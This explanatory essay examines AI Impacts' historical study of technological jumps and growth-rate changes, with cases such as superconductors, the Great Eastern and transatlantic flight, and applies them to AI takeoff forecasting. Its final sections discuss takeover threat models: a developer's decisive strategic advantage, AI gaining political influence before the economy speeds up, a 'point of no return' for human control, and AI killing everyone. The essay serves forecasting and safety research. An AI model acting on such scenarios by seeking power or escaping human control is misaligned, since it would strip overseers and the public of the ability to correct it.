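# Jumps and changes in growth rate in AI Impacts' study of technological progress

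## How AI Impacts measured jumps and changes in growth rate

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop and with what effects. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal, Daniel Kokotajlo and others there studied 38 historical trends in technology, including the height of the tallest buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. They were looking for jumps, single steps that carried a trend as far as it would normally have gone in decades or centuries. They also found trends that started improving much faster and kept up the faster rate. The two patterns are easy to confuse in hindsight, and the group measured jumps far more carefully than changes in rate.

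The project began with a list of candidates, *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (AI Impacts, 2014), and a main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), which the researchers revised for years. In August 2015, the group offered $50 to $500 for further examples (AI Impacts, 2015). Researchers used somewhat different methods until 2019, when the group tried to make them consistent. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the main results in April 2020.

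AI Impacts studied past technologies because of a disagreement about whether AI would progress gradually or abruptly. If AI approaches human ability gradually, people can see it coming, for instance by extrapolating its performance or counting the workers it replaces. Grace (2015) pointed out in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* that such indicators are much less useful if progress is abrupt. The researchers also thought that an abrupt arrival was more likely to surprise people and to shift power on a large scale. Past technologies could at least provide a starting estimate of how often abrupt progress happens.

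### What the two patterns look like

Suppose a metric (a quantity measured over time) has gained 2 units a year for as long as anyone has kept records. A new machine then adds 100 units overnight, after which the metric goes back to gaining 2 a year. This is a jump without a change in growth rate. On a graph, it appears as a sloping line, a vertical step, and a second line parallel to the first. After the jump, the metric stays 50 years ahead of its old trend.

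Now suppose that the metric starts to gain 20 units a year, without an overnight jump. The graph has a corner but no gap. The metric is not ahead of schedule on the day of the change, but six years later it is 54 years ahead, and the lead grows by another nine years every year. If the metric jumps and starts growing faster at the same time, the line steps up and then continues at the steeper slope.

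AI Impacts calls a jump a "discontinuity" and measures its size by how many years of progress at the past rate it was worth. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 years or more is large. A change in growth rate is a sharp and lasting change in how fast a metric improves, with or without a jump. The researchers set no formula or threshold for these changes. Where a graph had an obvious corner, they noted it and in some cases gave the average rate on either side.

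### From a new record to a number of years

The calculation starts with choosing a metric, and there are usually many options. A new cotton gin might raise the amount of cotton that a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or change the number of injuries. It could cause a jump in one of these metrics without changing the others. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers chose metrics of natural interest for which they could find data, and excluded those that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square or the weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street.

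AI Impacts next decided whether the trend up to the new point was linear, gaining the same amount every year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage every year. They used another shape only if the data very clearly had one. They tended to treat a trend that did not curve upward as linear, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards exponential.

The past rate of progress is the average rate between the first and last points of that trend. The researchers did not fit a line through all the points, so the ones in between matter only for choosing the curve and its starting date. For a linear trend the sums are:

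past rate = (last value − first value) ÷ (years between them)

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − (years since the last value)

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the values.

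Because of that last subtraction, if a metric doesn't change for a century and then makes up all the missing progress in a day, the size of the jump is zero.

The formula also gives a result when the earlier trend is too short or irregular to extrapolate with confidence. So Grace judged, case by case, whether the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The jumps that passed this subjective test are called robust, and more than three quarters of the jumps failed it.

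### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The metric is the highest such temperature for any known material. Mercury, the first superconductor, set the record at 4.15 K (kelvins, or degrees Celsius above absolute zero) in 1911. The record rose slowly for decades, and the standard theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1986 a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen reached 35 K. A year later a related compound, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K.

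AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) models the years up to 1986 as a single linear trend. The maximum temperature rose from 4.15 K to 35 K in 75 years, a gain of 30.85 K, or 0.41 K a year. The step from 35 K to 93 K was 58 K, or about 141 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a jump of 140 years, which Grace judged robust.

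Three other records on this metric were smaller jumps, and Grace judged none of them robust. Niobium nitride was 14 years ahead in 1941, the ceramic of 1986 was 26 years ahead, and a bismuth compound that reached 105 K in 1987 was ten years ahead. The 1986 discovery won a Nobel Prize, but it was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. On the graph, it is only slightly above a line that had always been somewhat uneven.

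AI Impacts puts the new growth rate at 5.7 K a year, fourteen times the old one, so this case has both a jump and a rate change. Grace saw it as a striking example of a technology that brings a new rate of progress more than a jump.

It is less clear how long the new rate lasted. A thallium compound reached 125 K in 1988, and according to Physics Today's *Critical Temperature Nears 135 K in a Mercury‐Based Superconductor* (1993), nobody beat it until a mercury compound passed 130 K five years later. The record thus rose by 90 K in two years and then by about 10 K in the next five. AI Impacts' data run to 2015 and include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at 203 K, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. A straight line from 35 K in 1986 to 203 K in 2015 rises by 5.8 K a year, so the reported rate seems to depend heavily on that one material.

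According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record at ordinary pressure stood at about 133 K for more than 30 years. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) then reported 151 K in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. This is not a jump by AI Impacts' formula, because even at the average rate between 1911 and 1993, 18 K equals only about 11 years of progress, and about 33 years had passed. On this narrower metric, the period after 1986 looks like a burst followed by a long pause, which doesn't fit well with a lasting change in growth rate.

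### What counts as a jump depends on the curve and the third point

Whether a metric's growth rate has changed depends on the curve it is compared with. An exponential trend, for example, keeps getting steeper on an ordinary graph. A metric that starts at 100 and grows by 5 percent a year gains 5 units in its first year and 57 in its fifty-first. That is a big change in growth rate relative to a straight line, but no change relative to a curve that grows by 5 percent a year.

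For superconductors, the size of the jump and the change in growth rate both depend on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. If the record temperature grew exponentially from 1911 to 1986, it grew by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, the step from 35 K to 93 K equals about 34 years of progress, and the jump shrinks from 140 years to 33, which makes it moderate instead of large. Growth from 1986 to 2015 was about 6 percent a year, so the growth rate roughly doubled, whereas under a linear trend it rose fourteenfold.

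Other cases depend just as much on the assumed trend. Grace's first estimate that nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of progress in one step came from counting doublings in explosive power per weight, and a linear trend would have made the figure far more extreme. The tonnage of British warships had eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. The researchers knew of the hyperbola but still counted the eleven jumps in their totals, in line with their general policy of not searching for better-fitting curves.

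When a trend seemed to have entered a faster period, the researchers generally started a new trend at the third point, because a single surprising record might be a fluke and two in a row are better evidence that fast progress will continue. Until then, they compared each record with the old, slower average, so a change in growth rate alone can be counted as one or more jumps.

If a metric gains 1 unit a year for a century and then, without any step, 50 units a year, with one new record each year, the first fast record counts as a jump of 49 years. The second counts as a jump of 33 years, because the average has barely moved. Only the third is on schedule. The bismuth superconductor of 1987 is a real example. Its gain of 12 K was a ten-year jump only against the average since 1911, which YBa2Cu3O7 had by then raised to about 1.2 K a year. The gain was unremarkable compared with progress since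 1986.

Whether a change in growth rate also counts as a jump depends partly on how far apart the records are. If the imaginary metric had a new record every month, the first fast one would represent about four years of progress at the old rate. That is below the ten-year threshold, so the same change in growth rate would not produce a jump. Land speed records were a similar case. Their rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but they followed one another so closely that none was a jump relative to a single linear trend. Grace found that 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp rate change also had a jump at the same time, and some of that overlap may come from how jumps are counted.

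### The totals and the problem of selection

| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can produce jumps in several metrics. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, produced a jump in both passenger speed and the speed at which an army could deliver a weapon. The other nine events behind the large robust jumps are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and YBa2Cu3O7. Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if this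 list gained or lost more than three entries.

On average, large robust jumps made up only 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend. They accounted for 14 percent of all the progress on an average trend, and 38 percent on the trends that had at least one.

These shares can't be applied to technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, paying for examples and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts acknowledges this and offers the counts only as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. That seems right for the finding that 12 of 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large robust jump. But this figure could also be too low, because the data for some trends cover only a short period and the researchers may have missed jumps outside it.

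In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to get around the problem by using a list that other people had compiled for other purposes. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether it had ever progressed in a jump. Nineteen had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Sempere judged that 12 of the technologies, or 24 percent, had made big jumps. On the guess that a closer look would confirm a third of those jumps as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, the share falls to 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

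The guess of one third is the weak part. In a reply to Sempere, a member of the AI Impacts project noted that the group had investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three, a somewhat higher share than a third. The member also gave a reason to guess lower. Many of Sempere's entries are whole fields, such as robotics, and a field with dozens of technologies will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere answered that the broad and narrow entries had the same share of big jumps, 24 percent each.

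Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts' for estimating how common sudden progress is, but less useful for distinguishing jumps from changes in growth rate. For example, radar is on the list of big jumps because it improved so quickly during the Second World War, but it did so through several successively better versions, which could equally be a change in growth rate.

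## Historical cases, and whether jumps bring faster progress

Grace wrote that if the pattern in AI Impacts' cases is real, a jump greatly raises the chance of more fast progress. The cases are mixed. Some of the largest jumps led to nothing for decades, and some of the sharpest accelerations came without a clear jump.

| Case and metric | Jump (years) | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
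| *Great Eastern*, 1858 (ship size) | 416 | 0.4% a year | no larger ship for about 40 years |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (structure height) | about 9,000 | 8 m in 7,000 years | 84 m in a century, then none for almost 4,000 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 (explosive power per weight) | about 6,800 | 0.1% a year | about 60% a year until 1960 |
| Jet cars, 1964 (land speed) | none on a single line | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
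| Printing press (books produced) | about 180, not robust | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years |
| Argon flash, 1943 (light intensity) | about 1,000, not robust | 0.5% a year | 90% a year |
| Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 (airspeed) | 19 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 (crossing speed) | 351 | 0.22 knots a year | 7 knots a year |

### Jumps without lasting faster progress

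The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship, for voyages to the Far East. At its launch in 1858 it had about six times the volume of any other ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The record tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) for those warships had grown by about 0.4 percent a year since 1637 and stood at 3,853 in 1855. The *Great Eastern* had a tonnage of 22,990, which put it 416 years ahead of that trend.

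That figure depends heavily on the choice of trend. If warship tonnage was following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in about 1869, the jump shrinks to 11 years, or 13 by weight. But on such a curve, no ship of 1858 could have been much more than 11 years early, however large it was. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* uses length instead and puts the jump at about 40 years. The ship was 211 metres long, nearly twice as long as its predecessors.

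Whatever its size, the jump didn't start a period of faster progress. The owners never filled the *Great Eastern*'s cargo holds and ran the ship at a loss for years before selling it. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, or one with a larger gross tonnage until 1901. According to The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*, ordinary liners grew from 3,270 gross tons in 1845 to 10,499 in 1889 and 14,349 in 1897, still short of the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915. Ships were growing quickly, but from the size of earlier liners rather than from that of the *Great Eastern*.

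The first transatlantic telegraph cable, also laid in 1858, was an even briefer advance. It was a jump of about 2,085 years of progress for a 140-character message, but the cable failed after about a month. Messages went by ship again for eight years, until a second cable produced another jump of about 1,335 years.

The Pyramid of Djoser is harder to classify. Over some 7,000 years the tallest structures had gone from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Egyptians built one of 62.5 metres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts this jump at about 9,000 years. Four successively taller pyramids followed within about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres high, so Grace saw the jump as only the start of a change in growth rate. But then nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, or more than a fifth taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. The century of fast growth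 was brief compared with that pause, though far longer than the year or so over which AI Impacts measured the faster rate for cars.

Nuclear weapons brought both a jump in explosive power and much faster progress, at least for 15 years. AI Impacts' data show only the jump because they end with the first bombs. In about 1,100 years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per unit of weight to nearly twice its power. The bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times its power, a jump worth about 6,800 years of progress at the old exponential rate. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that by 1960 there were devices with a thousand times the energy density of the first nuclear weapon. That works out to one doubling every 18 months, compared with one every 600 years before the war.

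### Faster progress without a clear jump

Telecommunications may be the clearest example of progress speeding up without a jump. The metric is the amount of data a link can carry per second, multiplied by the distance. According to Korzekwa, it doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards, yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. Korzekwa was unsure how to interpret this, because a smooth curve with a steadily rising growth rate also fits the whole period, in which case the growth rate never changed abruptly.

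The land speed record clearly began to rise faster in the 1960s, but the fast period was very short. Jet-propelled cars first took the record in 1963. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found that the first jet car was neither ahead of the trend nor part of the faster period. The acceleration began with the second jet car, in 1964, and the paper measured the new rate of 164 mph a year only up to 1965. If that rate had continued for a decade, cars would have reached about 2,000 mph by the mid-1970s, and none has come close.

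The researchers found no jumps of ten years or more when they fitted a single straight line to the history, but they found four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when they split it into several lines. The first two fall near the start of the fast stretch, so whether this acceleration came with a jump depends on whether one line or several are used.

Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years after it. The data are totals for whole centuries, given at intervals of 50 or 100 years. They include a jump at the time of the printing press, but Grace thought it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries and found the faster growth a clearer effect.

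Grace also judged the jump in the brightest artificial light not robust. In 1943, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, used explosives to make argon gas flash about 45 times as intensely as the previous record. Grace's earlier rate of half a percent a year is an average over more than two thousand years, most of them without much progress. Korzekwa measured from 1800 and got a doubling time of about ten years. At roughly that rate, the flash equalled less than a century of progress instead of a thousand years.

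The later acceleration is enormous on either baseline. Intensity grew by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years. If that average includes the argon flash, removing it still leaves growth of nearly 80 percent a year. But the flash produced the jump, while most of the later growth came from lasers, a different technology invented 17 years after it.

### Why the two can share a cause

The Fairey Delta 2, a British experimental jet, raised the airspeed record by 310 mph in 1956. That equaled 19 years of progress at the previous rate of 16 mph a year. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record then rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965. This is a clear but modest case of a jump followed by faster progress.

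The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in June 1919, was a much larger jump, and its cause is easier to see. Between 1841 and 1909, the speed of the fastest crossing by ocean liner rose from 11 to 26 knots, or 0.22 knots a year. The British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown then crossed in a modified bomber at 106 knots. At the old rate, that gain of 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. It took ten, so the jump was 351 years. By 1945 the record was 288 knots, a gain of 7 knots a year since the flight. AI Impacts counted further jumps of 19 and 25 years during this period of faster progress.

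Aircraft became four times as fast as ships gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, or not ahead at all if one compares average speeds for both. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. For 16 years planes improved in both speed and range without affecting the Atlantic record. Once they had enough range to cross, all their gains in speed entered the record on the same day.

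A jump and a faster rate of progress might go together because a new technology that improves faster than the old one can build up a lead before it meets some threshold for entering the record. Once it meets the threshold, its lead appears as a jump, and the record then improves at the new technology's faster rate. Without a threshold, there may be no large jump. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, so steamships could make the crossing before they were fast enough to set records. Korzekwa estimates that crossing speed took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam.

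Grace argued that someone watching the right trends could have foreseen another Atlantic jump. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7. It raised the speed at which a weapon could be delivered across the ocean from 288 to about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to roughly 500 years of progress at the previous rate. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. It has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and an observer could have calculated that the record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range.

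Rockets were not obscure by then, since a German V-2 had reached an altitude of 174,600 metres in 1944. So the argument seems sound, but a forecaster has to pick the right technology and threshold in advance. The missile also shows that the mechanism needn't lead to lasting fast progress. An object goes into orbit at about 15,000 knots, so this metric had little room left to grow after 1957.

Korzekwa offers a more general reason to expect faster progress after a major advance. The first version of a technology usually lacks many improvements that are easy to find, and people learn how to make them once they have something to work on. For example, the first laser didn't produce a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. On this account, progress can speed up even after an unimpressive first version, and so without a jump. Korzekwa also gives computer hardware as a counterexample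 to the pattern, since it has improved remarkably smoothly through several major changes in the underlying technology.

### Testing the count of 14 out of 15

Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump and 15 had a sharp change in growth rate. If the two patterns were unrelated, one would expect about eight of those 15 to have a jump, and fewer to have one when the rate changed. Grace found that 14 did. The exception is presumably land speed, and splitting that trend into several lines would make the count 15 out of 15.

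The trends are not independent, however. Four of the 38 are about the heights of structures and three are about crossing the Atlantic. The trends within each set share many records, so the same pyramid or flight can count several times.

AI Impacts' formula also creates some of the overlap, because it can count a change in rate as a jump. If growth becomes k times as fast just after one record and the next record comes t years later, the jump is kt − t, or (k − 1)t, years. For land speed, where k is about 91, a gap of six weeks between records is enough for a jump of ten years. For four other cases the sums are:

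| Case | Growth rate multiplied by | Gap between records | Jump from the rate change alone | Jump measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors, 1987 | 14 | 1 year | 13 years | 140 years |
| Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 6 | 7 months | 3 years | 19 years |
| Atlantic flight, 1919 | 31 | 10 years | 300 years | 351 years |
| Printing press | 2.4 | 100 years | 140 years | about 180 years |

When records follow one another closely, a change in rate can produce small jumps but not large ones, so most of the superconductor jump must be a real step. After a long gap, a change in rate can account for most of a very large jump. For the 1919 flight, this explanation fits the threshold mechanism. The record rose in a single day because no plane had made the crossing before, but the rise was about as large as ten years of aircraft progress. For books, totals a century apart don't show whether production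 rose suddenly or gradually.

A jump can also cause the opposite error by inflating the growth rate that seems to follow it. If a metric gains 2 units a year, jumps by 100 and goes back to gaining 2 a year, its average over ten years that include the jump is 12 units a year. The growth rate then seems to have risen sixfold when it hasn't changed. AI Impacts' figure of 129 mph a year for airspeed has this problem, because the period starts with the record before the Fairey Delta 2 and so includes that plane's 310 mph jump. Without the jump, the average is about 100 mph a year, so the table above has a factor of 6 instead of 8.

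The same correction lowers the new rate for superconductors from 5.7 to about 3.9 kelvins a year. The period of fast progress in land speed includes the first two jumps found with the split lines. The period used for Atlantic flights starts after the jump, so that rate needs no correction. The acceleration remains in all of these cases, but the published figures overstate it in some.

A larger difficulty is that the count gives the share of accelerating trends that also had a jump. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the share of jumps that are followed by faster progress, which Grace didn't report. At least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps, or 70 percent, also had a matching acceleration. The share of individual jumps that bring faster progress could be much lower, because those 20 trends contain 88 jumps and a trend counts among the 14 if only one of its jumps coincides with a rate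 change.

Grace called the finding a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it, and noted that the numbers might be slightly off because nobody had measured them carefully. A member of the AI Impacts project later described a preliminary, unpublished analysis that suggested a different conclusion. The researchers considered two simple models. In one, a technology follows an underlying trend that depends only on time, so a large advance does not change how advanced the technology is likely to be years later. In the other, advances of random size arrive at random times, and a large one leaves the technology permanently further ahead. In their data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the percentage rate of progress afterwards.

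This evidence is also weak, because the data set was small and probably incomplete, and the researchers did no rigorous statistics. They were also mostly interested in trends that stay close to one exponential, and a trend whose growth rate changes sharply doesn't. Both findings could therefore be right, if most large advances don't change the rate of progress but a few that introduce a new method do. The *Great Eastern* was a bigger ship, while planes, lasers and nuclear weapons were new methods with a lot of room for improvement.

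## What a jump and a faster rate each mean for AI takeoff forecasts

Suppose that AI would need another 50 years, at its present rate of progress, to reach some capability. A one-time jump worth 20 years of progress would leave 30 years. If progress instead became ten times as fast and stayed that way, only five years would be left. A jump subtracts years from a forecast, and a change in growth rate divides them:

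time left = (years left at the old rate − size of jump) ÷ (factor by which progress speeds up)

If both happened at once, the capability would be (50 − 20) ÷ 10 = 3 years away.

The 20-year jump shortens the wait more for capabilities less than about 22 years away, and the tenfold rate shortens it more for those further off. A capability 15 years away would arrive immediately with the jump and in a year and a half at the faster rate. One 500 years away would still take 480 years after the jump, but only 50 at the faster rate.

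The division only works if the faster rate lasts. If progress ran at ten times the old rate for two years and then returned to the old rate, it would cover 20 years' worth and need another 30 years for the rest. The capability would arrive after 32 years, only slightly later than with the jump. Several historical accelerations, such as the one in land speed, were also short-lived.

### Warning, correction and one developer's lead

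These differences matter for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. A jump gives no warning of the capabilities it brings, but it leaves the usual amount of time between later advances. If progress instead becomes ten times faster, people can see every stage coming but have a tenth of the time to react to each.

Developers also learn about the faults of AI systems partly by using weaker ones. A 20-year jump skips the systems that would have appeared in those 20 years, along with the chance to find their faults. At the tenfold rate, all of those systems appear, but if a fault takes a year to understand, developers will by then be using systems that would have taken ten more years to appear at the old rate.

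If one developer makes the jump alone, its rivals are 20 years behind until they copy it. If everyone speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead is still six months long, but it now contains five years of progress at the old rate. A small lead in time can therefore become a large lead in capability when progress is fast enough. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* seems to go too far when it suggests that a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, arguably requires a large jump.

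The speed of progress relative to the past also doesn't determine how many years remain before a capability arrives. A tenfold acceleration still leaves 50 years if the capability was 500 years away, while a capability that is two years away on the current trend will arrive in two years without any acceleration. Legislatures and safety researchers need calendar time, so they can learn little from a forecast of "continuous" progress by itself.

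### How likely a large jump is

On the same page, AI Impacts examines eleven arguments that a jump is especially likely around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work). It finds none of them convincing but considers the question open.

One argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it would make enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps. Another argument is that a developer could run a huge number of copies of the first AGI as soon as it existed. But people can copy any software, and a new program usually replaces many copies of a slightly worse one. Copying therefore probably can't create a jump, though it can make an existing one bigger.

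A third argument relies on thresholds, like the range that planes needed to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts answered with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to build it, so they would probably build it early, while it was still very expensive. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons partly support this, because they were a huge jump in explosive power per weight but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The reply works best when people know about the threshold in advance.

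AI Impacts also relied on what it called an extremely low base rate of jumps in technology. When the researchers wrote the page, they had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which implies about a 3 percent chance of one over 30 years. The chance that a trend passes a particular level during a large robust jump is higher, around 14 percent, because a single jump passes many levels. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to whether AI will jump past human ability, but both figures are probably too high because of how the researchers chose their trends.

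If jumps tend to bring faster progress, a forecaster who has just seen the 20-year jump in the example above should allow for a faster rate as well as the jump itself. The jump alone moves the capability from 50 years away to 30, but if progress has also become ten times as fast, the capability is three years away. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 16.5 years, which is a poor guide to either. More measurements would soon show which case is right, but waiting a year for them would use up a third of the time in the faster case.

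### Fast progress without a jump

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff, the intelligence explosion, is about growth rates. AI that is good at AI research could help build better AI, which would be even better at research, and so on. AI Impacts noted that this could look like a jump to people living through it, although strictly it is not one, because each step is only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts' main objection to the argument was that feedback loops of this kind are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate the world.

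In a 2021 podcast interview, Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace said that for an intelligence explosion to start without warning, AI's usefulness for AI research would first have to go suddenly from poor to good, which would itself be a jump. If that usefulness grows gradually, people would have warning. The historical study is therefore more informative about whether an explosion would start suddenly than about how fast it would become.

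The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a gradual takeoff of this sort. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

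### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At today's growth of roughly 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

The test does not distinguish jumps from changes in growth rate. The following examples start from growth of 3 percent a year and assume a one-year doubling eventually happens.

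| What happens | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|
| World output jumps by 20 years of growth, or 81 percent | slow |
| World output jumps by 25 years of growth, or 109 percent | fast |
| World output grows 10 times as fast, doubling in 2.3 years | slow |
| World output grows 30 times as fast, doubling in 9 months | fast |
| AI's output triples every year | slow |
| AI's output grows tenfold every year | fast |

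Applied to world output, the 20-year jump in the opening example would count as a slow takeoff, because output would more than double over a four-year period that includes the jump, but not over any single year. The example's tenfold rate would also count as slow if it lasted long enough for output to double once.

The last two rows involve no sudden change in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI's output equals that of humans and then triples in a year, total output doubles in that year. Total output also doubled over the previous four years, as AI's output rose from almost nothing to match that of humans. If human output keeps growing by 3 percent a year, the economy grows by about 6, 11, 24, 53 and then just over 100 percent in successive years.

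If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI's output begins that year at only about an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by only about a quarter in the four years before that, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI's output has followed a smooth curve.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines whether a fast takeoff in this sense would be new. The researchers searched estimates of world output since prehistory for any doubling that happened before output had ever doubled over a period four times as long. They found two cases, both before 3000 BC. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and probably had not doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. It doubled again over the next 1,000 years, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years.

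By this standard the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. The two early cases are weak evidence that anything faster is possible, because the estimates are sparse. If two estimates are 6,000 years apart, nobody can tell whether output grew steadily between them or doubled in a few centuries. At least in these data, a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the past 5,000 years.

### Losing control before the economy speeds up

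Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that search, later argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this point and faster growth, but different abilities might be responsible for each, and each effect has its own delay, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time.

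An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be too expensive to replace many workers but cheap enough to advise a political faction. Gaining political influence might also be faster than building factories and getting past regulators, which might take years. Rival governments could keep their best AI secret, so that it did little for the economy. Kokotajlo compared this to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output was still on its old trend.

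The test can also be wrong in the other direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies take years to deploy AI widely, and growth then goes from 3 percent to 300 percent without stopping at 30. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test, but people would have had years of warning from impressive AI systems. Kokotajlo would instead judge the speed of takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. He would consider takeoff slower if there are small failures to learn from, AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several groups have advanced AI, and the world has already become strange.

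These conditions are closer to what matters for safety but, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, much harder to measure. He also thought economic growth could speed up first. The objection is therefore a good reason not to wait for faster economic growth as a warning, but it doesn't show that this warning is likely to come late.

### Whether past smoothness is a guide

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about this in an online discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, and that AI powerful enough to get around those obstacles could also end the world.

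Yudkowsky mainly objected to the idea that an AI with most of the components of a very powerful AI would have a large part of the powerful AI's impact. A tiny difference in design can have enormous effects, as in a nuclear reactor, where splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows if each is 1.001 times as large. After 10,000 generations, the growing reaction is about 22,000 times its original size, while the other has shrunk by about the same factor.

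This argument supports a sharp change in growth rate more than a jump. When the reactor passes the critical point, the number of neutrons starts to grow instead of shrinking, but it does not jump. An observer could see the critical point coming by measuring the multiplication factor, but would notice nothing unusual at that moment from the number of neutrons alone.

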